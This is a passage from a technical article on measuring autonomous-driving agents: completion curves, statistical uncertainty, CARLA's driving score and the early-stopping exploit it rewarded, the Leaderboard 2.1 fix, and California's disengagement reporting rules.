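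Infractions that do not end the run can disappear as well. A car can hit several others in CARLA and still have a route completion of 100%. In Learn-to-Race, a car with a single wheel off the track keeps going, so Herman and colleagues have a separate measure for it:

$$\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{t_u}{t_e}}$$

Here $t_u$ is the time spent with exactly one wheel outside the drivable area and $t_e$ is the length of the episode. A car that has exactly one wheel outside for 4% of the episode scores 0.8. Near misses are harder to catch, because a car that passes within a few centimetres of a pedestrian commits no infraction. Detecting them requires measuring distance or time-to-collision.

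Comfort also needs its own measure, but that measure can be faulty. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined Bench2Drive's comfort score for eight driving models and found a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. A corrected version based on distance reduced the correlation to 0.06. The fault helps explain some odd results in *TrajWAM* (2026), which compares a new driving model with earlier ones on Bench2Drive. TCP, a model from 2022, scores 47.8 for smoothness against TrajWAM's 15.3, even though TCP succeeds on only 15% of routes and TrajWAM succeeds on 75%.

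Sectors count equally even when they differ in difficulty. An agent that fails only on a hairpin bend gets the same score as one that fails only on a straight. City benchmarks have the same problem. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of 44 types of traffic situation. *Bench2Drive-Plan* found that different planners tend to do well on the same types, such as highway cut-ins and simple turns, and to struggle with accidents, roadworks, parking exits and junctions without signals. A planner's overall rate therefore depends on how many routes of each type the designers included.

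The choice of average can change which model ranks first. On Bench2Drive, TrajWAM succeeds on 75.5% of all routes and DeepSight on 71.4%. The benchmark also gives separate success rates for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Averaged over those five abilities, DeepSight narrowly leads by 70.2% to 69.9%, partly because it does better at emergency braking (78% to 65%). A developer who cared mainly about emergency braking would have good reason to choose DeepSight despite its lower overall success rate.

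## Comparing distributions of completion

Agents D and E are two invented drivers on a track of 10 sectors. D completes 5 sectors in every episode. E completes all 10 in half of its episodes and none in the other half. Both average 5 sectors, so a table of means would show a tie, although E finishes the track half the time and D never does. (D behaves like the car in the earlier preference test that always drops its passengers off halfway.)

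A high average completion rate can also hide how many scenes contain a failure. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, many simulated cars share each traffic scene, and in the average test scene 99.81% of them reached their goals. Yet 896 of the 10,000 scenes had at least one car that crashed, left the road or missed its goal, and almost all of those scenes had just one failure. A developer who uses these cars as background traffic would see a failure in about one scene in eleven.

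### The completion curve

The completion curve $S(k)$ is the share of episodes in which the agent completes at least $k$ sectors. We assume that an episode ends at the first failure, so the agent completes sectors in order. The table adds a third agent, F, which completes 5 sectors in half of its episodes and 8 in the other half.

| Agent | Sectors completed | $S(1)$ to $S(5)$ | $S(6)$ to $S(8)$ | $S(9)$ and $S(10)$ | Mean |
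|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | always 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| E | 10 or 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| F | 5 or 8 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 6.5 |

The mean is the sum of the curve:

$$\text{mean sectors completed} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} S(k)$$

This works because an episode with 7 completed sectors counts towards $S(1)$ through $S(7)$ only, so it adds 7 to the total before averaging. The last point, $S(10)$, is the success rate for the whole track.

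F's curve is never below D's, and it is higher from sector 6 to sector 8. Statisticians say that F stochastically dominates D. F then comes out ahead or level under any scoring rule that never gives less credit for driving farther. To see why, let $u(k)$ be the value of completing exactly $k$ sectors. The average value of an episode is

$$u(0) + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \big[u(k) - u(k-1)\big]\,S(k)$$

If $u$ never falls, every bracket is zero or positive, so raising any point of the curve can't lower the total.

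The curves of E and F cross, so their order depends on $u$. F is ahead on the first five sectors, the two are level on the next three, and E is ahead on the last two. By the formula, E is better only if the last two sectors are worth more than the first five together. This is probably true for a taxi, since a passenger gets little from a trip that stops short of the destination. It is not true for a test of how far a car can follow a lane, so F's higher mean is a fair reason to prefer it there.

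### Performance profiles

Plots of this kind already exist in reinforcement learning. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$. With $M$ tasks, $N$ training runs on each task, and $x_{m,n}$ the score of run $n$ on task $m$, the profile is

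$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores } x_{m,n} \text{ above } \tau}{M \times N}$$

If scores can't be negative, the area under the profile is the mean score, just as the sum of $S(k)$ is the mean in the discrete case. The median is the score at which the profile crosses one half.

Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks, because profiles often cross several times. On 55 Atari games, the algorithm IQN seems to be better than Rainbow at reaching scores at least twice as far above random play as an average human's, but worse at reaching lower scores. They suggest summarising such profiles with the interquartile mean, which drops the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs and averages the rest, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from a target score. Neither measure would separate D from E, because both have an interquartile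 mean of 5 sectors and, with a target of 10, an optimality gap of 5.

Their profiles also need a change before they suit driving, because a completion curve has to count single episodes. In their main case study, each run's score is its average over 100 test episodes. If someone trained D and E several times each and averaged this way, every run would score about 5 and the two profiles would look nearly the same.

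### Failure rates sector by sector

The curve also shows where an agent fails. The failure rate at sector $k$, among the runs that reach it, is

$$h(k) = \frac{S(k-1) - S(k)}{S(k-1)}, \qquad S(0) = 1$$

and multiplying the survival rates gives back the curve: $S(k) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(k))$.

Suppose agent G drives 100 episodes, of which 60 end in sector 3, 20 end in sector 8 and 20 reach the finish. All 100 runs reached sector 3 and 40 reached sector 8, so the failure rates are 60% and 50%. The two sectors are about equally hard for this agent, even though three times as many runs ended in sector 3. If the developers fixed sector 3 completely and nothing else changed, G would finish 50% of its runs, since half would still fail in sector 8.

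Early failures thus leave later sectors untested. If G failed in sector 3 every time, $h(8)$ would be zero divided by zero, and no improvement in sector 8 could change the score. Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, encountered this problem on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.39 km and contain 93 traffic scenarios each. If an agent has an 80% chance of handling each scenario and its first failure ends the run, it would get through 4 scenarios on average, and only about 1.4% of runs would reach the 20th. Zimmerlin cut the routes into short pieces with one scenario each and kept up to 15 pieces per scenario type, 400 in all.

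Starting episodes at varied points along a track has the same benefit, because the car then visits every sector even if it often fails in earlier ones. It also removes a selection effect. Suppose half of all episodes take place in rain. In rain the car fails 80% of the time in sector 3 and 50% of the time in sector 8, while on a dry road it never fails in sector 3 and fails 10% of the time in sector 8. Of 100 runs from the start line, 10 wet ones and 50 dry ones reach sector 8, and 10 of those 60 fail there, a rate of 17%. If the runs started at sector 8, the rate would be 30%, because most of the wet runs would no longer end in sector 3.

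Both figures are valid, but the 17% describes cars that have driven to the sector from the start, while the 30% describes the sector itself. Starting speed also affects the result, as with the restarts in Learn-to-Race, so a cautious tester would report both kinds of run and how many runs reached each sector.

Developers can also plot completion against difficulty. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two simulated cars beside a lane in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. For each driving agent, they estimated the gap width at which half of the runs would get through without contact. This was 2.51 metres for HiP-AD, which uses six cameras, and 3.38 metres for SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model. The order reversed when street barriers and a vending machine formed the gap. SimLingo then got through cleanly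 at widths down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest limit of any agent, while HiP-AD's limit was 2.85 metres, the widest. The estimates are rough because there were only three runs per width. For another agent, TFv6, the estimate is 2.84 metres, with a 95% interval of 2.59 to 3.14.

### What fifty episodes can establish

Suppose one agent finishes the track in 45 of 50 episodes and another in 40 of 50. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in such a rate. With observed rate $\hat p$, $n$ episodes and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

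$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 45 successes, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and for 40, from about 67% to 89%. The simpler textbook interval has zero width when every episode succeeds, which would imply certainty after a handful of runs. Rates for late sectors are based on fewer runs. Agent G failed in 20 of the 40 runs that reached sector 8, which gives an interval of 35% to 65% for its failure rate there.

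The two intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is well established, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The first agent is ahead by 10 points, with an interval from about −4 to 24, so the second agent could still be better.

Adding episodes makes a comparison more precise, but only slowly. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same formula gives about 200 trials for distinguishing 80% from 90%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, runs 10 episodes per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way on a task with a 50% success rate. It recommends at least 100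 episodes for comparing policies task by task.

Running both agents on the same routes can reduce the number of routes needed. The comparison then depends only on the routes that one agent finishes and the other fails. If the 45 and 40 completions came from the same 50 routes, the strongest possible evidence for the first agent is that it finished all 40 routes the second did, plus five more. If two agents were equally good, one of them would be the only finisher on all five such routes one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, so even this result would miss the usual 5% standard.

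An agent with a perfect record can still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$, the largest failure rate reasonably compatible with the record. After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and a developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one failure per thousand. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% for the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. This is slightly lower than the bound implied by $3/n$ because it comes from a two-sided interval, which corresponds to a failure rate of about $3.7/n$.

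### Stopping early and counting partial progress

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that running more episodes after an inconclusive comparison and testing again invalidates an ordinary test, because each test is another chance to find a winner by luck. If two agents are equally good, testing at the 5% level once halfway and again at the end raises the chance of a false winner to about 8%. Their test, STEP, fixes the maximum number of trials and the total error rate in advance. After each pair of trials it either stops with a verdict or continues, and it spreads the permitted error over the whole sequence. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

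STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial progress with a test called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_n$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and the old policy's progress, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts using earlier trials. If $\xi$ is 0.5 and the new policy completes 8 of 10 sectors against 4 for the old one, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.2. The evaluator declares the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20, which would take 17 such results in a row. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check $X$ after every trial.

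On five simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as sorting fruit, STEP needed a total of 1,280 out of a possible 2,000 trials to compare two policies by success alone. N-SCORE needed 598 when it used scores for completed subtasks. On real robots, STEP needed 376 trials and N-SCORE needed 286, out of a possible 500.

Sector counts would probably bring a similar reduction in the number of trials needed in driving. However, N-SCORE compares mean progress, which is the same for D and E, so it would not distinguish them, whereas a test of success rates would do so quickly. Both tests assume independent trials under constant conditions.

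### Training runs are not episodes

All these calculations describe particular trained agents. Showing that one training method is better than another requires training several agents with each method, because the network starts from random weights and the agent explores partly at random. Repeating the training with a different seed (the number that initializes the random number generator) can produce an agent that drives noticeably differently. Running a thousand episodes with one agent measures that agent precisely but gives almost no information about what the next training run would produce.

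In their study of unfamiliar towns, Khanzada and Kwon treat the training seed as the independent unit. They trained each method with five seeds, tested every agent on 60 episodes per town, and calculated an interval from the five success rates:

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean over seeds, $s$ the standard deviation between them, $n$ the number of seeds and $t$ a multiplier that grows as $n$ shrinks. In one town their method succeeded in 85.6% of episodes, with an interval from 84.0% to 87.2%, and the closest rival in 82.5%, with an interval from 79.3% to 85.7%. The intervals overlap. But when they subtracted the two methods' results seed by seed, the average difference was 3.1 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.9. Without this pairing, the same figures would give an interval from just below zero to about 6.3, so the case for a real difference depends on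 it. Khanzada and Kwon themselves call the margin modest.

Three seeds are common, but the interval then extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five seeds. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on driving planners, compares methods over three seeds of 220 CARLA routes each. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were typical in reinforcement learning. After training five well-known Atari algorithms 100 times each, they concluded that reliable comparisons of the usual median score would take 50 to 100 runs, far more than is feasible for most groups.

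A bootstrap can combine both sources of uncertainty. It imitates a repeat of the whole experiment by drawing from the results already in hand:

1. Draw as many training seeds as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each seed drawn, draw its episodes with replacement in the same way.
3. Calculate the quantity of interest, which could be the mean, one point of the completion curve, or the difference between two methods.
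4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose five seeds of one method succeed in 49, 48, 46, 44 and 23 of 50 episodes. The overall rate is 210 out of 250, or 84%. Treating these as 250 independent episodes gives an interval from 79% to 88%. The two-stage bootstrap gives a wider interval, about 64% to 97%, because one of the five training runs went badly and five runs are too few to show how often that happens. Listing the five results would be just as useful.

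The method can only redraw existing training seeds, and Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, though their bootstrap redraws runs separately for each task and does not redraw episodes. The method also needs enough tests of each agent. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a suitable design, with three training seeds and nine evaluations of each agent, but it reports the average score.

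Episodes from one agent may not be independent. For *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon drew the 50 episodes in each setting from only three traffic seeds and five starting seeds. That allows at most 15 combinations, so many of the episodes were repeats, and a Wilson interval based on 50 would be too narrow as a guide to new situations. The collision counts in *MOVER*, which come from recorded scenes, have the same problem. One version of its planner had 18 collisions and another had 29, among 15,357 cases. Even if all the cases were independent, a test of the difference would give a p-value of 0.14. Consecutive cases share a scene, so the evidence for a difference is even weaker.

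### Measured variation in CARLA

Fixing the seed does not make CARLA repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, including twice from an identical command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics simulation diverged. They therefore count every run as a separate draw.

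Zimmerlin measured how much this kind of variation affects an average. He tested one trained model on every available instance of four scenario types, which had between 23 and 127 instances each. For each type, he then drew $N$ of the driving scores at random with replacement, averaged them, and repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows the standard deviation of those averages, in points on the 100-point driving score.

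| Scenario | Mean score | $N = 5$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 15$ | $N = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing roadworks using the oncoming lane | 71.0 | 15.3 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Right turn without signals | 80.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Oncoming cars intruding into the lane | 90.0 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Loss of control | 92.6 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

He settled on 15 routes per scenario and judged that an improvement of more than 10 to 15 points on one scenario is unlikely to be chance. That threshold seems somewhat lenient, because the table describes the noise in one model's average. A comparison includes the noise in both models' averages, which multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4. Two standard deviations of the difference are then about 15 points for the three steadier scenarios and 25 for the roadworks. Testing both models on the same 15 routes could lower these thresholds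 if the models tend to do poorly on the same ones.

Averages over all 400 routes vary much less. When Zimmerlin repeated both training and testing with new seeds, these averages generally moved by no more than 2 to 3 points. Testing alone could account for most of that. If the other scenarios vary about as much as these four, the average has a standard deviation of around 1.2 points even without retraining.

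Some benchmarks are less noisy. NAVSIM replays fixed recordings, so a given planner gets the same score every time. *CLOVER* (2026) trained its planner three times, and the scores differed by less than 0.02 points. Small gaps on NAVSIM are therefore repeatable, but they may not hold on other recordings.

*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway work zones, tested two planners once each on 85 CARLA routes. It found them too close to separate and did not treat the result as a ranking. If its routes vary as much as Zimmerlin's, each planner's average driving score has a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points.

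## Combining completion with penalties, and the incentive to stop early

Route completion does not account for collisions, so a benchmark has to penalise them separately. *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation* (Huang, 2021) describes how CARLA's benchmarks have handled collisions. The original 2017 benchmark recorded them but let the run continue, and a car succeeded if it reached its goal within the time needed to drive an ideal path at 10 km/h. Its successor, NoCrash, ended the run at any collision above a set magnitude, so a crash ten metres from the goal counted the same as one at the start. The Leaderboard lets the car continue after a collision but lowers its score.

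### The driving score in Leaderboard 2.0

According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for one route is

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P, \qquad P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where $R$ is the route completion in percent, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6 and hitting a fixed object by 0.65. The factor is 0.7 for running a red light, for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and for staying stuck in a traffic scenario until its four minutes run out. It is 0.8 for running a stop sign. Each time the car completes a quarter of the route, the simulator compares its speed with that of nearby traffic and applies a factor between 1 and 0.7 if it was too slow. Distance driven off the road earns nothing.

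A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$. So does a car that drives 36% of the route without an infraction and then stops.

The overall score is the average of the route scores, so the average completion and average penalty aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose a car finishes one route with a penalty of 0.2 and drives 20% of another without infractions, which gives a penalty of 1. It scores 20 on both routes, so its overall score is 20. Multiplying its average completion of 60% by its average penalty of 0.6 would instead give 36.

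### Why it paid to stop

Every extra kilometre adds the same amount to route completion, but each new infraction shrinks everything the car has earned so far. Zimmerlin worked out where the loss overtakes the gain. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometres, $x$ the fraction of it that the car drives, and $I$ the average penalty factor per kilometre. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score is approximately

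$$DS(x) \approx 100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

Its slope is $100\,I^{xL}(1 + xL\ln I)$, which is zero at

$$x = -\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

The score rises up to this point and falls beyond it. Zimmerlin estimated $I = 0.43$ for his own agent, so penalties lower its score by about 8% every 100 metres. One kilometre into the route, the next 100 metres add 10% to the distance completed, so driving on raises the score. Five kilometres in, they add only 2%, so driving on lowers it.

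The best stopping distance, $xL = -1/\ln I$ kilometres, is the same for every route at least that long. For Zimmerlin's agent it is 1.18 km. On a route of 10.295 km, the average length of the official test routes, the formula predicts about 4.2 points if the agent stops at 1.18 km and 0.02 if it drives to the end.

Stopping early raises the score whenever $I$ is below $e^{-1/L}$, which is 0.907 for a route of 10.295 km. This threshold is equivalent to one vehicle collision every 5.3 km, or about two per route. The penalty at the best stopping point is always $1/e$, or 0.37, nearly the same as for two vehicle collisions. A team that wanted the highest score would therefore have its car stop after about the distance it usually covers with two collisions.

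Real infractions happen one at a time and partly by chance, which weakens the result slightly. If vehicle collisions occur independently, at an average of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the expected penalty after $d$ kilometres is $e^{-0.4\lambda d}$. This is milder than the steady version, which gives $0.6^{\lambda d}$, or about $e^{-0.51\lambda d}$. For an agent with $I = 0.43$ whose only infractions are vehicle collisions, the best stopping distance moves from 1.18 km to about 1.5 km. The threshold for stopping early rises from about two collisions per route to 2.5.

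### The test on long routes

Zimmerlin's agent had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite, and nothing in its training rewarded stopping early. He added the stop by hand: the agent used its speed sensor to measure how far it had driven, and at a set distance its target speed dropped to zero. After 180 seconds the simulator classed the car as blocked and ended the route, which carries no penalty. The check for slow driving did not matter either, because it first applies after a quarter of the route, and a car that parks after a tenth never gets that far.

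On the 20 official validation routes, stopping after 1 km cut route completion from 70.1% to 8.0% and raised the driving score from 0.70 to 4.81. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, repeated the comparison with two more agents, one of which was trained without data from the test town. They averaged three evaluations of each.

| Agent | Stops after 1 km | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
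|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerlin's thesis | no | 70.1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Zimmerlin's thesis | yes | 8.0% | 0.59 | 4.81 |
| Trained on all towns | no | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns | yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | no | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The parking rule alone made the scores three to seven times higher. The formula underestimates the scores of full drives, predicting 0.05 points for the thesis agent, which actually scored 0.70. The measured score is an average that includes some routes with few infractions, which contribute much more than the rest. The conclusion still holds, because 0.70 is far below 4.81. For comparison, PDM-Lite scored 40.2 without stopping early and completed 92% of the route.

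In the competition, Zimmerlin set the stop at 1.5 km, because early results suggested that the secret test routes contained fewer traffic scenarios than the validation routes. The five entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list from the Leaderboard 2.0 test server each completed at most 18.1% of their routes, and the best scored 6.9 points out of 100. These researchers infer that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not. Other evidence supports this besides the low completion, which could also mean that the cars got stuck. CarLLaVA's team, which had the leading entry, acknowledged using the strategy. The infraction penalties also fit, since they range from 0.31 to 0.50 and the formula gives 0.37 for a car that stops at the best moment.

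The competition ranking therefore depended on the choice of stopping point as well as on driving skill. It was also noisy, with repeated submissions of the same agent scoring more than a point apart, a large difference relative to the leading score of 6.9.

### Dividing by distance, and shortening the routes

Zimmerlin's remedy is to divide the number of infractions by the distance driven, $d$:

$$\widehat{DS} = R \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j/d}$$

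With steady infractions this is about $100\,x\,I$, which is proportional to the distance. In the test on 20 routes, the agent that drove on scored 5.02 and the one that parked after 1 km scored 0.98. Dividing by distance raises all scores, so Zimmerlin multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 for this test to make the penalties harsher. One vehicle collision per kilometre then multiplied the score by 0.12. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a study of biases in driving agents, reports a distance-normalised score on the long validation routes and the official score on two other benchmarks.

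The harsher factors matter for safety. Suppose a car on a 10 km route hits one pedestrian and finishes. With the original factors, its normalised score is $100 \times 0.5^{0.1}$, or 93, more than the 90 it would get for stopping at 90% of the route without an infraction. With the harsher factors, its score is 79, so stopping early scores higher. On a very short route, even the original factors are too harsh. One vehicle collision in 150 metres is a rate of 6.7 per kilometre, which leaves about 3 points. Anyone who adopts this score has to choose factors that suit the length of the routes.

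*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead shortens the routes to about 150 metres, with one traffic situation in each, because scores on long routes vary widely. For example, three runs that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1 respectively. Bench2Drive launched with the same multiplying penalty as Leaderboard 2.0, but a car seldom has time for two collisions in 150 metres, so parking at a fixed distance no longer helps.

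The effect of length is clear in Zimmerlin's results. His agents scored around 85 on his short single-scenario routes, while closely related agents scored about 1 on the full-length original routes.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) tests planners on both short scenarios and long routes, because only the long routes show whether errors build up and whether the car can keep following its route. Even on Bench2Drive's short routes, a car can gain by stopping early. If it stops after more than 60% of the route without an infraction, it scores higher than if it had finished with a vehicle collision. The benchmark's success rate removes this advantage by counting both cars as failures, but it also counts a missed stop sign the same as a collision with a pedestrian.

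### Leaderboard 2.1

The organisers changed the official formula in March 2025. In their notice, CARLA Leaderboard complained that participants were no longer trying to complete the route but "to find out the best possible moment to stop". The routes and scenarios stayed the same. The new penalty is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

where $c_j$ is a coefficient for each type of infraction. The last two columns compare the scores of a car that finishes its route with exactly one infraction.

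| Infraction | Coefficient $c$ | Score under 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.7 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.6 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Red light, failure to yield to an emergency vehicle, or scenario timeout | 0.4 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Stop sign | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |

(The sample result on CARLA's page for version 2.1 shows a penalty of 0.8 for a car that ran one red light, where the formula gives 0.71.)

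The first infraction reduces the score by almost the same percentage as before, but later ones reduce it by a much smaller percentage. Two vehicle collisions leave 41.7 points instead of 36, and ten leave 12.5 instead of 0.6.

If infractions are steady, the score under 2.1 always rises with distance. Let $C$ be the sum of the coefficients that the car collects per kilometre. Then

$$DS(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + C L x}, \qquad \frac{d\,DS}{dx} = \frac{100}{(1 + C L x)^2} > 0$$

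The same holds on average if infractions of one type occur at random at a constant rate, because none of the coefficients is above 1. Stopping at a fixed distance, as Zimmerlin's agent did, no longer improves the score.

However, the reward for driving on can be very small. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes the new penalty as a strong incentive to complete the route, which is true for a good driver. But for an agent with $I = 0.43$ whose infractions are all vehicle collisions, the formula gives 4.9 points after 1.18 km, 7.2 at the halfway point and 7.7 at the end, so the last five kilometres add only half a point.

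The organisers also wrote that with the new formula "the early stopping strategy will no longer be valid." That claim is too strong, because it doesn't hold for a car that stops in response to a particular danger. The argument below is derived from the formula, and no one has reported using this strategy under 2.1.

A car that halts cleanly at 90% of its route scores 90. If it drives on, hits one pedestrian and finishes, it scores 50. More generally, suppose a car with a clean record has driven a fraction $x$ of the route and has a probability $q$ of committing one infraction with coefficient $c$ before the end. Finishing is worth $100\,(1 - q\,c/(1+c))$ points on average, so stopping is better when

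$$q > (1-x)\,\frac{1+c}{c}$$

At 90% of the route, a car raises its expected score by parking if its chance of hitting a pedestrian on the remaining stretch is above 20%. At 98%, the threshold is 4%. Version 2.0 has the same thresholds for pedestrians, since one pedestrian collision halves the score in both versions.

Under 2.1, the incentive to stop early is strongest for cars with the fewest infractions. A car with no infractions scores more by stopping anywhere past the halfway point than by finishing with a pedestrian collision. Under 2.0, that threshold was the same for every car. Under 2.1, a car that has already had three vehicle collisions must be past 76% of the route before stopping scores more, because a pedestrian collision then lowers its score by a smaller proportion. The incentive may well matter more, therefore, as agents improve.

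It is reasonable to rank a stopped car above one that hits a pedestrian. Ideally, though, an agent would learn to wait for the pedestrian to cross and then drive on, which scores 100. But a car that stops for good loses points only for the distance it leaves unfinished, which is too weak a penalty. If ending a route blocked had a coefficient of 0.4, the same as running a red light, the car that stops at 90% with no other infractions would score 64, still above the 50 for hitting a pedestrian but below the 71 for finishing after running a red light.

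Both versions remain in use, which makes published driving scores hard to compare. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous traffic scenarios, adopted the 2.1 formula. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still multiplies the older factors. The organisers advise against comparing results across versions.

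### One score or separate rates

Huang argued in 2021 that the driving score is not a reliable proxy for good driving. A competition still needs a single number to rank its entries, and publishing the formula in advance at least prevents the organisers from choosing weights to suit the results. Researchers who want to know what an agent does wrong need more detail. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* separates completion from penalty to show whether a low score comes from too little progress or too many violations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) also counts unfinished routes by cause (the car left the route, got blocked or ran out of time) and reports each type of safety violation per kilometre.

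The infraction penalty depends on how far the agent drives. In Zimmerlin's test, the same agent's penalty factor improved from 0.04 when it drove on to 0.59 when it parked, although its driving was no safer. Collisions per kilometre would have been a fairer comparison, and the Leaderboard already reports infractions per kilometre.

Separate rates can also reveal trade-offs that the score hides. In one of Zimmerlin's experiments, the agent received the true velocities of nearby road users, information that the competition does not provide. These are the results on his short routes, averaged over three training seeds:

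| | Standard agent | With true velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 84.8 | 82.8 |
| Pedestrian collisions per km | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The extra information slightly lowered the agent's driving score, but the agent also hit far fewer pedestrians, which the score alone would not reveal. Many people would accept some extra damage to cars for that improvement. Pedestrian collisions are rare enough that their rate is uncertain, so a careful researcher would run more routes before choosing between the two versions.

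Rates are a flawed measure because they depend on where the car drove. If an agent parks after 1 km, its collision rate covers only that kilometre, and a kilometre of motorway is easier than one through a city centre. In a simulator, researchers can give every agent the same routes and report completion beside the rates, but they usually can't do this on public roads.

### Distance per disengagement

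Companies that test automated cars on public roads have long published a similar rate, the distance driven per disengagement. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control because of a technical failure or a safety concern. In 2014, California, where much of this testing takes place, began requiring companies with testing permits to report disengagements. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the reports for December 2024 to November 2025, which cover more than 9 million miles.

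The department warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Each company chooses its own roads, and the reports exclude driving under a commercial deployment permit. Companies with cautious test drivers also look worse, because a driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble produces more disengagements than one who waits.

California no longer requires companies to file disengagement reports. The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, confirms that the reporting requirement has ended. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the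 old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Companies must instead report several kinds of event, along with the miles they drive, including system failures that made a test driver take over and hard braking during testing. The California DMV's regulations define hard braking as slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report must state what the car was braking for, and "no recognized object" is one possible answer. These requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

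Anyone can divide the new counts by the miles driven, but companies still choose which roads they drive on, so the resulting rates will be only a little easier to compare.

The new rules also require companies to report every immobilisation, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The report must say how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Until now, according to the Assembly's paper, the department learned of such cases only from the news and social media, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic signals and left Waymo's cars stopped in the road. In CARLA, a car that stops this way loses only the credit for the rest of its route.

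## Using route completion as the training reward

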